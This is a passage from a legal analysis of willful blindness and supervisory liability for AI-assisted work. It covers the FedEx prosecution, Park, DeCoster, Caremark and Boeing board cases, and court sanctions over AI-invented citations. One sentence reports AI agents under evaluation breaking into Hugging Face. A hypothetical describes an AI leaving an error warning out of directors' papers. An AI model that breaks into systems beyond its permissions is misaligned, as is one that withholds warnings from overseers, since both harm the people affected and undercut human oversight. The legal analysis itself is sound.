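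Federal prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 over shipments for illegal online pharmacies. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, recounts that drug enforcement officials, the Food and Drug Administration and Congress had allegedly warned the company several times. The government dropped the case four days into the trial without explaining why. The judge had reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx knew of the illegal drugs and intended their illegal distribution. Because prosecutors had to prove intent as well as knowledge, the case did not test willful blindness alone, but it suggests that even warnings from the authorities may not be enough to convict a company.

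Just Security draws a similar line for AI developers, who are unlikely to be criminally liable for knowing about general risks but might be if they ignore repeated, credible warnings of a specific harm or suppress warnings from their own staff. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, make a similar argument about users. If someone asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and it sends out other agents that copy masses of copyrighted material, they argue that such a general instruction is not evidence that the user knew about the copying or was willfully blind to it. People who gave their machines vague goals in the die-roll experiments would be hard to punish for the same reason.

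General awareness can turn into specific suspicion. If a manager knows that 60 percent of a system's reports are false, she can infer that any given report is probably false without any further clue. The same is true of flat-roof reports if she knows that most of them are wrong, even if the overall error rate is 1 percent. If the firm promised its clients an error rate below half a percent, the rate itself is the legally relevant fact, so a manager who strongly suspects it is higher cannot defend herself by saying that she never doubted any particular report.

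These possibilities give a supervisor a reason to avoid statistics. A manager who asks for error rates by type of roof may learn that the next flat-roof report is probably false, and from then on she has to look. If she never asks, she never forms the belief needed to meet the first requirement. Willful blindness therefore does little about the manager in the earlier example who escaped liability under a recklessness rule by not asking for the error rate. Her expected liability stays at $0 unless she already suspected that the rate was high.

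### Is it really knowledge?

Many scholars think courts should not equate willful blindness with knowledge at all. The law professor Ira Robbins objected that "deliberate ignorance is not knowledge." If a legislature requires knowledge and a court accepts something else, the court convicts people whom the statute does not cover.

Judge Susan Graber made the statutory version of this argument in her dissent in Heredia's case. Congress had used phrases such as "knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe" elsewhere in the same drug law, but wrote only "knowingly or intentionally" in the provision Heredia had broken. The Ninth Circuit majority replied that "reasonable cause to believe" is a lower standard, based on what a reasonable person would think, so its use elsewhere is little evidence of whether knowledge includes deliberate ignorance. That seems a fair answer to the textual point,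 but it doesn't explain why judges rather than Congress should decide that knowledge and deliberate ignorance deserve the same punishment.

Graber also thought the doctrine was unnecessary. If a husband comes home at one in the morning every Friday with lipstick on his shirt, his wife "knows" about the affair even if she never asks, and jurors can infer in the same way that a drug courier knew. This inference works well for couriers but less well for a supervisor with one unread warning, who may really not have known.

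Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, defends the doctrine but concedes Robbins's point that willful ignorance is not knowledge. He calls treating the two as equivalent a legal fiction that courts may use when the ignorant person is as culpable as a knowing one would be. In his example, a car company's chief executive suspects that managers are faking emissions tests. When advisers offer to investigate, the executive tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never mention the matter again.

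Sarch thinks the *Model Penal Code* definition is both too narrow and too broad. It leaves out someone who thinks there is a 30 or 40 percent chance that a suitcase contains drugs and carefully avoids looking, although he is clearly willfully ignorant. It includes someone who puts the chance at 60 percent but has no feasible way to check, although he has done nothing to stay ignorant. Sarch's definition requires serious suspicion and a deliberate failure to take reasonably available steps to find out. How much suspicion is enough may depend on the harm at stake. Checking an AI-assisted draft often takes little effort, so a supervisor who sees a one-in-three chance of a dangerous error and deliberately doesn't check could be willfully ignorant under Sarch's definition but not under the Code's.

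Sarch also proposes extensions that could cover the two managers who usually escape liability. One would let courts treat repeated, reckless failures to find out as knowledge, if the person is culpable enough. Another would attribute knowledge to a corporation whose employees culpably keep other employees ignorant. Ferzan (2020), reviewing *Criminally Ignorant*, found the corporate argument particularly illuminating but noted that other theorists may not accept all of Sarch's conclusions. Both extensions are proposals for reform, and a court that follows the Supreme Court's test would have trouble adopting the first, because the Court designed the test to exclude recklessness.

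David Luban's *Contrived Ignorance* (1999) weakens the claim that willful blindness is always as culpable as knowledge. Luban distinguishes people by their aims and by what they would do if they knew. A "fox" has already decided to do wrong and arranges his ignorance as a defense, which makes him as bad as any deliberate wrongdoer. An "unrighteous ostrich" would rather not know but would go ahead anyway if she did, so treating her as a knowing wrongdoer seems about right. A "half-righteous ostrich" avoids learning the truth because she would stop if she knew it, and Luban considers her closer to reckless.

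The house survey manager is a half-righteous ostrich. If she found an error, she would pay the $5,000 for a second visit, so she avoids looking. Her willingness to pay makes her less culpable than a manager who would have sent out the false report anyway, but a knowledge-only rule gives her the clearest reason not to look. The Supreme Court's test does not distinguish between the two managers because neither of its requirements concerns what the defendant would have done if she had known the truth.

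Kennedy dissented alone in Global-Tech, thirty-five years after his dissent in Jewell. He cited Luban's article when he questioned whether willful blindness is always as culpable as knowledge. The third players in Bartling, Engl and Weber's experiment also seem to have doubted this, since they punished willfully ignorant deciders less than knowing ones for the same unfair result. However, those deciders had only an even chance of doing harm, which is arguably less than the high probability that willful blindness requires. Kennedy added that even if equal blame justifies equal punishment in criminal law, that reasoning doesn't apply to patent law, whose purpose is to promote invention.

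He is right that blame is a weak reason for using the doctrine in civil cases. But the incentive argument from Jewell applies well there, because a company that can avoid paying damages by hiding facts from its own lawyer has a reason to hide them. The majority made a similar argument, saying it saw no reason to protect people who take deliberate steps to stay ignorant of patents they are probably helping others infringe. Deterrence is also the better justification for applying the doctrine to supervisors of AI-assisted work, and it applies to half-righteous ostriches as much as to foxes.

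### Measuring what a firm could have known

Proving what a supervisor believed is difficult, and harder still when the defendant is a firm whose information sits in databases that nobody has read in full. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* proposes to measure a corporation's knowledge by the checks its information systems could have run. Each possible check gets a score:

score = (1 − total error rate) / (1 + T/τ)

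Here T is the time the check takes and τ is a reference time that suits the context. A check that is instant and always right scores 1, and the score falls as the check gets slower or less reliable. The firm's score for a fact is the score of its best available check. If that score passes a threshold, the firm has constructive knowledge of the fact, whether or not anyone ran the check. Actual knowledge requires that the firm ran it.

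The paper defines willful blindness as deliberately avoiding an easy and reliable check of a fact while aware that the fact is very likely true. Its examples include filtering out alerts from an accurate compliance system and moving incriminating documents to where company searches won't find them. In a longer example, a regulator warns a bank about transaction patterns that suggest sanctions evasion. A search for those patterns would take seconds, but a senior manager tells the compliance team not to run any new searches until the next scheduled audit.

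The idea is useful for proving the second requirement of the Supreme Court's test. A supervisor will struggle to argue that checking was impractical if the log shows that the check would have taken two seconds and that she cancelled it. The idea also fits Sarch's definition, which depends on whether reasonable steps were available.

The formula helps much less with the first requirement, because it doesn't measure suspicion. If the fourth manager has software that could instantly check any of her thousand reports, the firm's score is close to 1 for every report, even though she suspects none of them. The definition mentions awareness of a high probability, but a court would still have to establish that awareness in the usual way. A court that relied on the score alone would punish people for not knowing what they could easily have found out, which amounts to constructive knowledge.

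The threshold is also arbitrary. The paper tests its formula on two imaginary firms, one with an old keyword search and one with a modern AI system, using 62 invented documents and a threshold of 0.7. On one question, both firms found the right documents without error. The AI system took about two seconds and scored 0.83, while the keyword search took about six and scored 0.63. The formula therefore treats the firm with the keyword search as not knowing a fact it had correctly looked up, because its search took about four seconds longer.

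The formula can also make review appear to reduce reliability. It combines the error rates of searching, generating and verifying as if they were independent, which the paper acknowledges may be false, and counts the whole check as wrong if any step is wrong. Suppose an AI system's drafts are wrong 10 percent of the time and a reviewer errs 10 percent of the time. The formula gives a total error rate of 19 percent, so adding the reviewer makes the firm appear less reliable. But a competent reviewer catches many of the bad drafts, and unless the rates already allow for this, the formula counts review only as another chance to make a mistake.

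The more troubling feature for supervisors is that the score depends on the checks a firm has available. Read strictly, a firm can know less by buying worse software. The paper tries to avoid that result in its example of a bank that keeps an outdated system for detecting money laundering while its competitors use better ones. It counts the better system as available because the bank had the data and staff to build it. But then someone has to decide which systems a firm ought to have built, which is an ordinary negligence question that can't be resolved with the formula.

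## Executives and directors under the Park and Caremark rules

To prove willful blindness, a prosecutor has to show what a supervisor suspected, but American food and drug executives can be convicted without that proof. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive who had the power to prevent certain violations and failed to do so is guilty of a crime, whether or not she knew about them. Company directors mostly face a more lenient rule. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, stockholders who sue directors for poor oversight must show bad faith.

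### Convicting a president who didn't know

Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Federal prosecutors charged the company and its president, Dotterweich, with shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs in violation of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, who received a $500 fine on each of three counts. An appeals court threw out his conviction because it thought only the company could be guilty, unless the company was a front for its president.

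In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Act does not require "awareness of some wrongdoing" from a person who stands "in responsible relation to a public danger". He admitted that this would cause hardship, but he thought Congress had preferred to put it on people who at least had a chance to inform themselves rather than on customers who had none. Under this reasoning, strategic ignorance does not protect an officer, because his chance to find out is the reason for holding him liable.

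The Act does exempt a seller from punishment if he received the goods in good faith with a signed guaranty from his American supplier that they were sound. A seller with this guaranty has much less reason to test the drugs himself.

Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that guilt is personal and that nobody had claimed Dotterweich knew about the shipments. Stockholders might hold a president responsible for mismanagement, but in Murphy's view he could be criminally liable for it only if Congress clearly said so.

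### Rodents in Park's warehouses

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 stores and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about signs of rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days in the Baltimore warehouse, where they found droppings along the walls and a hole gnawed in a bale of lime Jello. The agency wrote to Park again in January 1972. When inspectors returned in March, the building was cleaner, but they still found food that rodents had contaminated.

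Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial and argued that he had delegated sanitation to "dependable subordinates". After the January letter, he had spoken to the vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was investigating and would take corrective action. Park said he did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. On cross-examination he conceded that the system "wasn't working perfectly" and that he was responsible for any result in the company. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the court fined him $50 on each.

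An appeals court reversed the verdict because jurors might have convicted Park without finding any "wrongful action." The Supreme Court restored the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Chief Justice Burger wrote for a majority of six that the Act imposes "a positive duty to seek out and remedy violations" and, above all, a duty to take measures to prevent them. Prosecutors must show that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so.

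An officer can argue in his defense that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. He must produce some evidence of this, and the government must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he did have the power. A large workload doesn't establish powerlessness. In a footnote, Burger was willing to assume that one executive cannot control daily conditions in 874 stores, but he said this did not mean the executive could do nothing about basic sanitation in 16 warehouses. If the rule applied to house surveys, the manager with four hundred batches to review would have to show that she could not get help or hold the reports back.

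The appeals court had also thought jurors should not have heard about the 1970 letter. It concerned a different warehouse, and prosecutors did not have to prove that Park knew anything. Burger disagreed because Park had testified that he had great confidence in his staff, and the letter showed that he'd had reason to doubt them. Park's knowledge therefore weakened his defense, even though the offense did not require it. An executive who had received no earlier warning could have given the same testimony with less evidence to contradict it.

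Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting with two colleagues, read Burger's opinion as setting a negligence standard. He accepted that standard but complained that the jurors had never heard it. In his view, the trial judge had told them little more than to convict Park if they concluded he was guilty. Only $250 was at stake, so few people outside the courtroom had much reason to care whether the offense required negligence. The question mattered more once judges began to imprison executives who said they hadn't known about the violations.

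### What the DeCosters knew about their eggs

Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 its eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that, by an official estimate, made about 56,000 Americans ill. FDA inspectors found live and dead rodents, broken traps and, in one building, manure piled to the rafters. The company's safety plan described flock tests that had never taken place. Employees had also lied to auditors and bribed a federal inspector.

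The company pleaded guilty to two felonies and a misdemeanor. The father and son each pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor as responsible corporate officers. Their plea agreements stated that they had not known the eggs were contaminated when they shipped them, but had enough authority to detect and stop the sales if they had known. The government agreed that it had found nobody at the company who knew. Each man received three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

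The DeCosters' ignorance was mostly limited to the eggs themselves. Tests of the Iowa farms had found salmonella since 2006, and increasingly often through the fall of 2010. But until a federal rule took effect in July 2010, the company tested its eggs only once, in April 2009, after a restaurant customer in Minnesota had an outbreak, and the result was negative. The DeCosters could truthfully say they didn't know the eggs were contaminated, because they had hardly tested any. Under a rule based on actual knowledge, this would have been a strong defense. Willful blindness would also have been hard to prove, since a positive test in a barn doesn't make it highly probable that a particular shipment of eggs is contaminated.

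The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the prison terms by two votes to one. In *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016), Judge Diana Murphy wrote that the men were being punished for their own failure to prevent the outbreak, not for what their employees did, because they "knew or should have known" about the risks and the remedies. Judge Raymond Gruender agreed with the result but stressed that *Park* requires negligence. He thought a prison term based purely on someone else's violation would raise serious constitutional doubts.

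Judge Arlen Beam dissented because he saw no guilty mind, and perhaps not even negligence, in two executives running a large operation in an industry where salmonella is hard to avoid. He pointed out that they had recalled hundreds of millions of eggs once the FDA alerted them, and that Dotterweich and Park had never gone to prison. According to Katten's *DeCoster Rehearing Denied*, the full court declined to rehear the case in September 2016.

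Reading Park to require negligence is more lenient toward executives, but it makes paperwork more valuable because an executive can offer a written safety plan as evidence of care. Quality Egg's plan did not help its executives because inspectors could inspect the barns and find almost no records that anyone had carried it out. A court reviewing AI-assisted work would usually have only a log of approvals, which could be complete even if nobody had read the work.

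### How knowledge can still raise the penalty

Knowledge can turn a misdemeanor under the Act into a felony. The basic offense carries up to a year in prison, and the maximum rises to three years if the person intended to defraud or mislead, or had an earlier conviction. An executive who discovers contaminated food and ships it under a clean label risks a much longer sentence than one who never checked. But she can avoid both charges by not shipping it. The doctrine therefore rewards checking before release, since ignorance would not protect her from the misdemeanor.

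The incentive not to look is weaker once the food has left the warehouse. The trial judge faulted the DeCosters for ignoring positive farm tests. Until July 2010, no federal rule had required the company to follow up those results by testing its eggs. Had they never tested the farms, he would have had less evidence against them. He also found that they knew employees had deceived and bribed inspectors, and concluded that this was not a case of "a mere unaware corporate executive". The phrase suggests that an unaware executive might have received a lighter sentence, though she could still have been convicted. A prompt recall could also work in an executive's favor, but she would have to look for problems to know that one was needed.

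### Objections to the doctrine

The oldest complaint is that the doctrine punishes blameless people. Burger replied that executives take these jobs voluntarily, that the public depends on them, and that the Act does not demand the "objectively impossible". In 1948 the Senate voted to limit criminal liability to willful or grossly negligent violations, but negotiators from the two houses dropped the change. If Gruender is right that *Park* requires negligence, most of the moral objection disappears, because nobody goes to prison for someone else's carelessness alone. It still seems fair to worry about the stigma of a conviction for an ordinary lapse.

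A second objection is that capable people will refuse the job. Bill Marler, a food-safety lawyer, asks in his blog post *Under U.S. v. Park* why anyone would risk running a food company. But he also calls the case "seldom used", which makes a mass departure of executives unlikely. A more realistic danger is that executives will keep the job but give up the authority. Because liability depends on having the power to prevent a violation, a president might give all decisions about sanitation to a subordinate and arrange never to overrule him. That should not protect a president who could have kept the power, but a jury would have to recognize this even though the organization chart assigns the power to the subordinate.

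It is also unclear how much the doctrine deters. After the DeCosters were sentenced, prosecutors said that neither claims of ignorance nor delegation would shield executives, Katten reports. But the government rarely prosecutes executives under the doctrine, so researchers have few cases to study. The doctrine was 67 years old and still didn't prevent the conditions at Quality Egg, where manure piled up to the rafters. That is weak evidence against it, because nobody can count the outbreaks that fear of prosecution has prevented. For the same reason, supporters can't cite those outbreaks as evidence that it works.

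### What Delaware expects of directors

In a Delaware oversight case, stockholders sue directors on the company's behalf, claiming that the directors' failure to supervise cost the company money. The test comes from the Court of Chancery's decision in *Caremark* (1996), which the Delaware Supreme Court refined in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors can be liable if they "utterly" failed to set up a system for reporting and control, or if they had a system but "consciously" failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring warnings that reached them.

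Both branches of *Caremark* require bad faith, so carelessness is not enough. Delaware also lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes William Allen, the judge who wrote *Caremark*, as calling a *Caremark* claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

The best-known case under the first branch is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which arose from a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell ice cream that killed three people. According to VanHofwegen's case summary, managers received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, but the reports allegedly never reached the board, and its minutes did not mention them. The directors argued that they needed no system of their own because the government already regulated the company extensively and inspected it regularly. The court rejected this argument.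 As Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains, the judges said that nominal compliance with regulations did not imply that the board had a system for monitoring food safety.

Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) notes that the decision was unanimous and reversed a lower court's dismissal. The decision allowed the suit to continue but did not find the directors liable. It still removed much of the benefit to a board of not hearing about problems, because directors who had no way to learn about listeria could no longer defend themselves by saying that nobody had told them.

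In its *McDonald's* decision (2023), the Court of Chancery held that corporate officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. An officer's duty generally covers the part of the business she runs and includes passing serious warnings upward. This matters for AI-assisted work because the head of a claims or survey department will usually hear about bad output long before a director does. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes a later case in which the court refused to dismiss claims that certain directors and officers of eXp World Holdings had failed to respond in good faith to clear warnings of sexual misconduct.

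### A reporting system that reports little

Suppose the house survey firm is a Delaware corporation and its directors want to comply with *Caremark* while learning as little as possible. They form an AI committee that meets quarterly and receives a one-page summary. The summary gives the number of reports sent, the average turnaround time and the share that a human reviewer approved, which is always 100 percent. It omits how often the reports are wrong and how long each reviewer spent.

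These directors have not "utterly" failed to set up a system, so the first branch probably doesn't apply to them. Nor have they consciously ignored a warning, since none ever reaches them. A stockholder could still argue that they chose such a thin summary to stay ignorant, which would be bad faith. But it would be hard to show that they hadn't simply designed a poor form, unless the minutes record that somebody asked for the error rate and the others refused. After *Marchand*, a court might examine the system more closely if survey accuracy is central to the business, but the stockholder would still have to show bad faith.

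Two lawsuits against Boeing's directors suggest that directors who ask for better information take on little risk by doing so. The first followed the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. It survived a motion to dismiss and ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements ever in a suit of this type. Boeing's board also responded to the crashes by setting up an aerospace safety committee and making other reforms. In January 2024 a door plug blew out of a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, and stockholders sued again.

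Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed the second suit in August 2026. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), under the ruling, detailed reports of serious, recurring risks do not by themselves show bad faith. Bad faith requires a warning that clearly signals illegality or impending damage to the company, that the directors consciously ignore, and that relates closely to the harm that follows. Wachtell Lipton (2026) concluded that directors need not be omniscient or infallible, so long as they make a good-faith effort.

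The *Caremark* rule protects boards that ask for bad news, which many liability rules do not. It also protects boards whose response doesn't work. The DeCosters hired consultants, cleaned their barns and gave their hens a second vaccine. In Delaware, these efforts might well have counted as good faith, although knowing about bribery would not have. Under *Park*, they were not enough to keep either man out of prison.

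Few oversight cases reach trial. An article on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog dates what may be the first trial of a *Caremark* claim involving a public company director to July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) instead identifies the first *Caremark* trial as one involving Blue Bell's directors, which ended in March 2026. Both trials came about thirty years after the *Caremark* decision. Bloomberg Law thought the Blue Bell directors would very probably win, even though their testimony about how the company monitored warnings had "raised the court's eyebrows".

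### Delegating to a system instead of a person

Burger's reasoning in *Park* does not depend on the subordinate being human. If a dairy's president lets an AI system read the sensors and decide which batches of milk to hold back, he has delegated safety, as Park did. The first contaminated batch that gets through puts him on notice, just as the 1970 letter put Park on notice. If he keeps relying on the system without changing it, his trust in it becomes harder to defend.

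He might plead that he was powerless because nobody can predict what such a system will do. That argument should usually fail, because *Park* covers the power to prevent a violation as well as the power to correct it, and he could have kept some manual testing or declined to install the system. If the argument were accepted, an executive could gain a defense by buying software he could not overrule. The plea is stronger if no available test would have revealed the defect.

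The Park doctrine applies only to certain public-welfare laws, so it doesn't cover most uses of AI. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) argues that no existing crime squarely fits the July 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Criminal law generally requires a human with a guilty mind, and no human had decided to attack anyone.

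Slabe proposes a new offense modeled on a British law against failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant developed and deployed it, even if only for internal use. The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. The offense would apply to companies rather than their officers, although Slabe cites *Dotterweich* and *Park* as evidence that its principles are not foreign to American law.

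Under this proposal, a company that never tested its system could not benefit from having found nothing. Companies would have to prove they had taken care, so records of real testing would be their main defense. Slabe prefers this to strict liability because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express, and might deter useful work. But a defense of reasonable precautions gives companies a reason to collect impressive documents. Slabe expects prosecutions to examine the safeguards themselves in public, which would help only if the court could tell whether the safeguards worked as described. He concedes that offenses of this kind rarely produce convictions, but hopes they would still change industry practice.

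### Boards that don't understand their AI

Leo Strine, who wrote the *Marchand* opinion as Delaware's chief justice, leans toward holding companies strictly liable at first when their AI harms someone. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025) argues that a company's ignorance of how its AI works should be "the exact opposite of a defense". He doesn't expect managers to understand every output, but they should know how the system typically behaves in the situations they use it for. Later, companies might earn a defense by showing with reliable evidence that their AI was safer than human decision-making alone.

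Strine recommends that boards first ask how their company uses AI to make money. Directors of a bank that screens loans with AI should see the system work from both the loan officer's side and the customer's. He would also move oversight of AI risks from the audit committee, which is busy with the accounts, to a committee that knows the industry. The survey firm's directors would learn much more from a demonstration than from their one-page summary, especially if they chose the houses used in it.

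Strine gives the example of Enron, whose directors apparently never understood its hedges. Special entities had promised to protect the company if its stock price fell, but they were funded almost entirely with Enron stock, so the protection would disappear when Enron needed it. Strine thinks directors often keep quiet in such situations because they don't want to expose their own confusion. A chairman who asks the simple questions first may do more to fix this kind of ignorance than a change in the liability rule.

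His strict liability would fall on the company. The company's losses would affect directors, who might lose their seats, but stockholders seeking damages from them personally would still have to prove bad faith.

### When no human knew

Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, explains why rules that depend on knowledge work badly when a machine makes the decision. In Britain and Canada, a company's own guilt depends on what a senior person did and thought, though it can also be vicariously liable for the wrongs of lower-ranking employees. If an AI system produces a harmful result that no employee intended, knew about or could have foreseen, there may be no human wrong to attribute to the company. Some American courts have combined what several employees knew into a single corporate state of mind, but this doesn't help when none of them had the relevant knowledge.

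Petrin thinks true liability gaps will be rare, since most harm can be traced to someone's failure in designing, testing, choosing or supervising the system. Two may remain: cases where something unforeseeable happened although everybody took reasonable care, and cases where the offense requires knowledge or intent that the people behind the AI lacked. A strategic supervisor could use the second gap. If nobody at the survey firm reads the reports, nobody knows that one is false, and willful blindness can substitute for knowledge only if somebody suspected it.

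Under *Caremark*'s second branch, a director is liable only for consciously ignoring a warning. Suppose an AI system records a sharp rise in errors, and another system, which prepares the directors' papers, leaves it out as routine. No human has ignored the warning. A stockholder would have to argue instead that the reporting system was a sham, which falls under the first branch and requires proof that the directors utterly failed to set up a reporting system.

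According to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026), no Delaware court had decided a *Caremark* claim over a failure to oversee AI as of May 2026. In *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), a case about managers' duties, the Federal Court of Australia commented on directors' own use of AI, and Petrin describes the decision as possibly the first to do so. The court saw nothing inherently wrong with using AI to navigate board papers, but said that summaries used in place of careful reading "would warrant caution". It added that directors cannot use having received more information than they could cope with as an excuse, and that boards should adopt a formal policy instead of knowingly overlooking informal use.

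These remarks were not needed to decide the case, and they concern a duty of care, which is easier to breach than a duty to avoid bad faith. In Delaware, a director who missed a warning because she read only an AI summary would probably not have ignored it "consciously". But she would lack the protection that the state's corporate law gives directors who rely in good faith on information from certain officers and experts. Petrin says such provisions don't cover AI tools.

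Petrin expects managers' personal fault to matter less in the long run. Companies would owe their own duty to use AI safely, and managers would answer mainly for whether suitable systems and controls were in place. That would solve the problem of finding a human who knew. A manager's liability would also depend less on whether she read anything, but courts would need some way to tell whether her controls worked. If they judged controls by their description, the survey firm's one-page summary, with its 100 percent approval rate, would look adequate.

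## Supervising lawyers and invented citations in Hill v. Workday

Anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists, whereas outsiders struggle to tell whether a board's controls work. Court filings are therefore a good place to see what happens to a supervisor who didn't look at the work. Lawyers sometimes file documents citing cases that an AI system invented, and an opponent or judge discovers this by searching for the case. In *Hill v. Workday, Inc* (2026), Magistrate Judge Peter Kang of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sanctioned the head of a law firm over an invented case in a document he had not written, signed or read. The ruling appears to be unusual in that the main charge was a failure to supervise another lawyer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026).

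### The letter in Hill's lawsuit

Anthony Hill, a former in-house lawyer at the software company Workday, sued the company for discrimination. In July 2025 the two sides filed a joint letter about a discovery dispute. Hill's part cited *South Pointe Wholesale v. Vilardi* as a New York federal decision from May 2017, but no such decision exists. It also misdescribed a real case from Texas.

Katherine Cervantes had drafted Hill's part and signed the letter. According to Kang's account in *Hill v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), she used her firm's newly acquired AI tool, CoCounsel, which is part of the legal database Westlaw. She asked a paralegal to check the citations, but the paralegal missed one and Cervantes did not check it herself. She first suggested that Westlaw had garbled the citation of a real Kentucky case with the same name. Kang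 thought this highly improbable because the docket number, court and date were all wrong. He admonished her publicly and ordered four hours of training, but did not fine her, partly because she had responded the same day, accepted responsibility and was relatively junior.

Lenden Webb owned the firm and supervised Cervantes, and his name was in the letter's signature block. He missed the first hearing and did not answer a later order, which he said had not reached him. When he responded, he said that he had not researched or drafted the letter, so he had not thought the court wanted an explanation from him. For the same reason, he wrote, he "could not competently and truthfully respond" to the court's detailed questions. At a second hearing he admitted that he had not read the letter, checked it or supervised Cervantes's use of the AI tool. He had read the vendor's disclaimer about accuracy,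 but said a sales representative had told him there was "no way" the tool could invent anything.

This would not be willful blindness under the Supreme Court's test, because Webb had worked with Cervantes for seven years and had no particular reason to suspect this letter. Kang sanctioned him anyway, holding that supervisors who remain counsel of record (the lawyers the court lists as representing a party) "fail in their duty of supervision" if they do not question a defective filing, even one they neither drafted nor signed. At a minimum, he wrote, a supervising lawyer should read every filing and check its citations.

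Kang ordered Webb to pay $1,001 without help from the firm. Webb also had to take four hours of in-person training, two on supervising junior staff and two on using AI, and circulate the order and course materials within the firm. Kang gave him credit for the steps he had already taken, including adopting new citation-checking software and flying ten of his staff to a legal technology conference in Boston. But Kang noted "with some lingering concern" that Webb had not described any procedure for personally checking the citations in briefs filed under his name.

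### What Rule 5.1 requires of a supervisor

Most American states base their ethics rules for lawyers on a model written by the American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organization. Rule 5.1 covers supervision. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of Partners, Managers, and Supervisory Lawyers* (2006) and the American Bar Association's *Rule 5.1* (2024) divide it in the same way:

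- **Paragraph (a)** requires partners and managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures in place that give reasonable assurance its lawyers follow the rules.
- **Paragraph (b)** requires a direct supervisor to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyer she supervises follows them.
- **Paragraph (c)** makes a lawyer responsible for a colleague's violation if she ordered it, or knew of the specific conduct and ratified it. A partner or supervisor is also responsible if she knew of it in time to avoid or reduce the consequences and took no reasonable action.

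Paragraph (c) on its own would reward a partner for leaving drafts unread, because she can't ratify or be expected to remedy a violation she doesn't know about. If she reads the draft, notices a doubtful case and does nothing, she becomes responsible. Texas once had a rule much like this. Under an older text in the University of Houston Law Center's *Rule 5.01 Responsibilities of a Partner or Supervisory Lawyer*, supervisors were subject to discipline only for violations they ordered, encouraged, knowingly permitted or knowingly failed to remedy. The commentary in the Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) now refers to the rule's duties for managing and supervising lawyers.

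Paragraphs (a) and (b) remove most of the reward for not looking, because a supervisor breaches them by not making the required effort, whatever she knew. Kang quoted California's official comment on the rule, which says that a supervisor can violate (b) without violating (c). Webb could truthfully say he knew nothing about the invented case and still be in breach. New York has also changed its counterpart to (c), so that a supervisor who "should have known" of a subordinate's violation is responsible for that violation as well as for supervising badly.

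A firm could meet a "reasonable efforts" standard by issuing a policy and running a seminar, without ever checking whether anyone follows either. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, an advisory opinion issued in July 2024, explains how the model rules apply to generative AI. Under the opinion, managers should set clear policies on permitted uses, and supervisors should make sure that lawyers and other staff are trained and comply. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not need to reread every contract it summarizes. The opinion is stricter about court filings, for which lawyers must review the AI's output, including its citations, and correct any errors before submitting it. A sales representative's promise would not have justified less checking even for the contracts, because it is not a test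 of the tool.

### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also gives lawyers a duty to the court. A lawyer who signs or files a document, or later argues for it, certifies that to the best of her knowledge and belief its legal arguments have a basis in law. That belief must rest on "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so she can't satisfy the rule merely by being unaware of a problem. Courts judge the inquiry objectively and don't require bad faith to find a violation.

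*Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the District of Wyoming, shows that a signer's ignorance matters little under this rule. Rudwin Ayala, a lawyer at the national firm Morgan & Morgan, asked the firm's in-house AI tool to add case law to pretrial motions. Eight of the nine cases in the motions did not exist. The motions also carried the electronic signatures of his supervisor, T. Michael Morgan, and Taly Goody, the local counsel who had sponsored both men's admission to the court. Apparently neither had received a copy before Ayala filed them.

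Judge Kelly Rankin sanctioned all three lawyers. He called Morgan's reliance on an experienced colleague "understandable", but held that making no inquiry at all can't be reasonable. General permission to sign would not have excused Morgan and Goody. Claiming they had never given permission would not have excused them either, because they knew it was Ayala's practice to add their names. Rankin fined them less than Ayala because they had not drafted the motions. He did not sanction either firm. Morgan & Morgan had trained its staff not to use the tool as Ayala did, and it had since added a notice telling users to verify the results.

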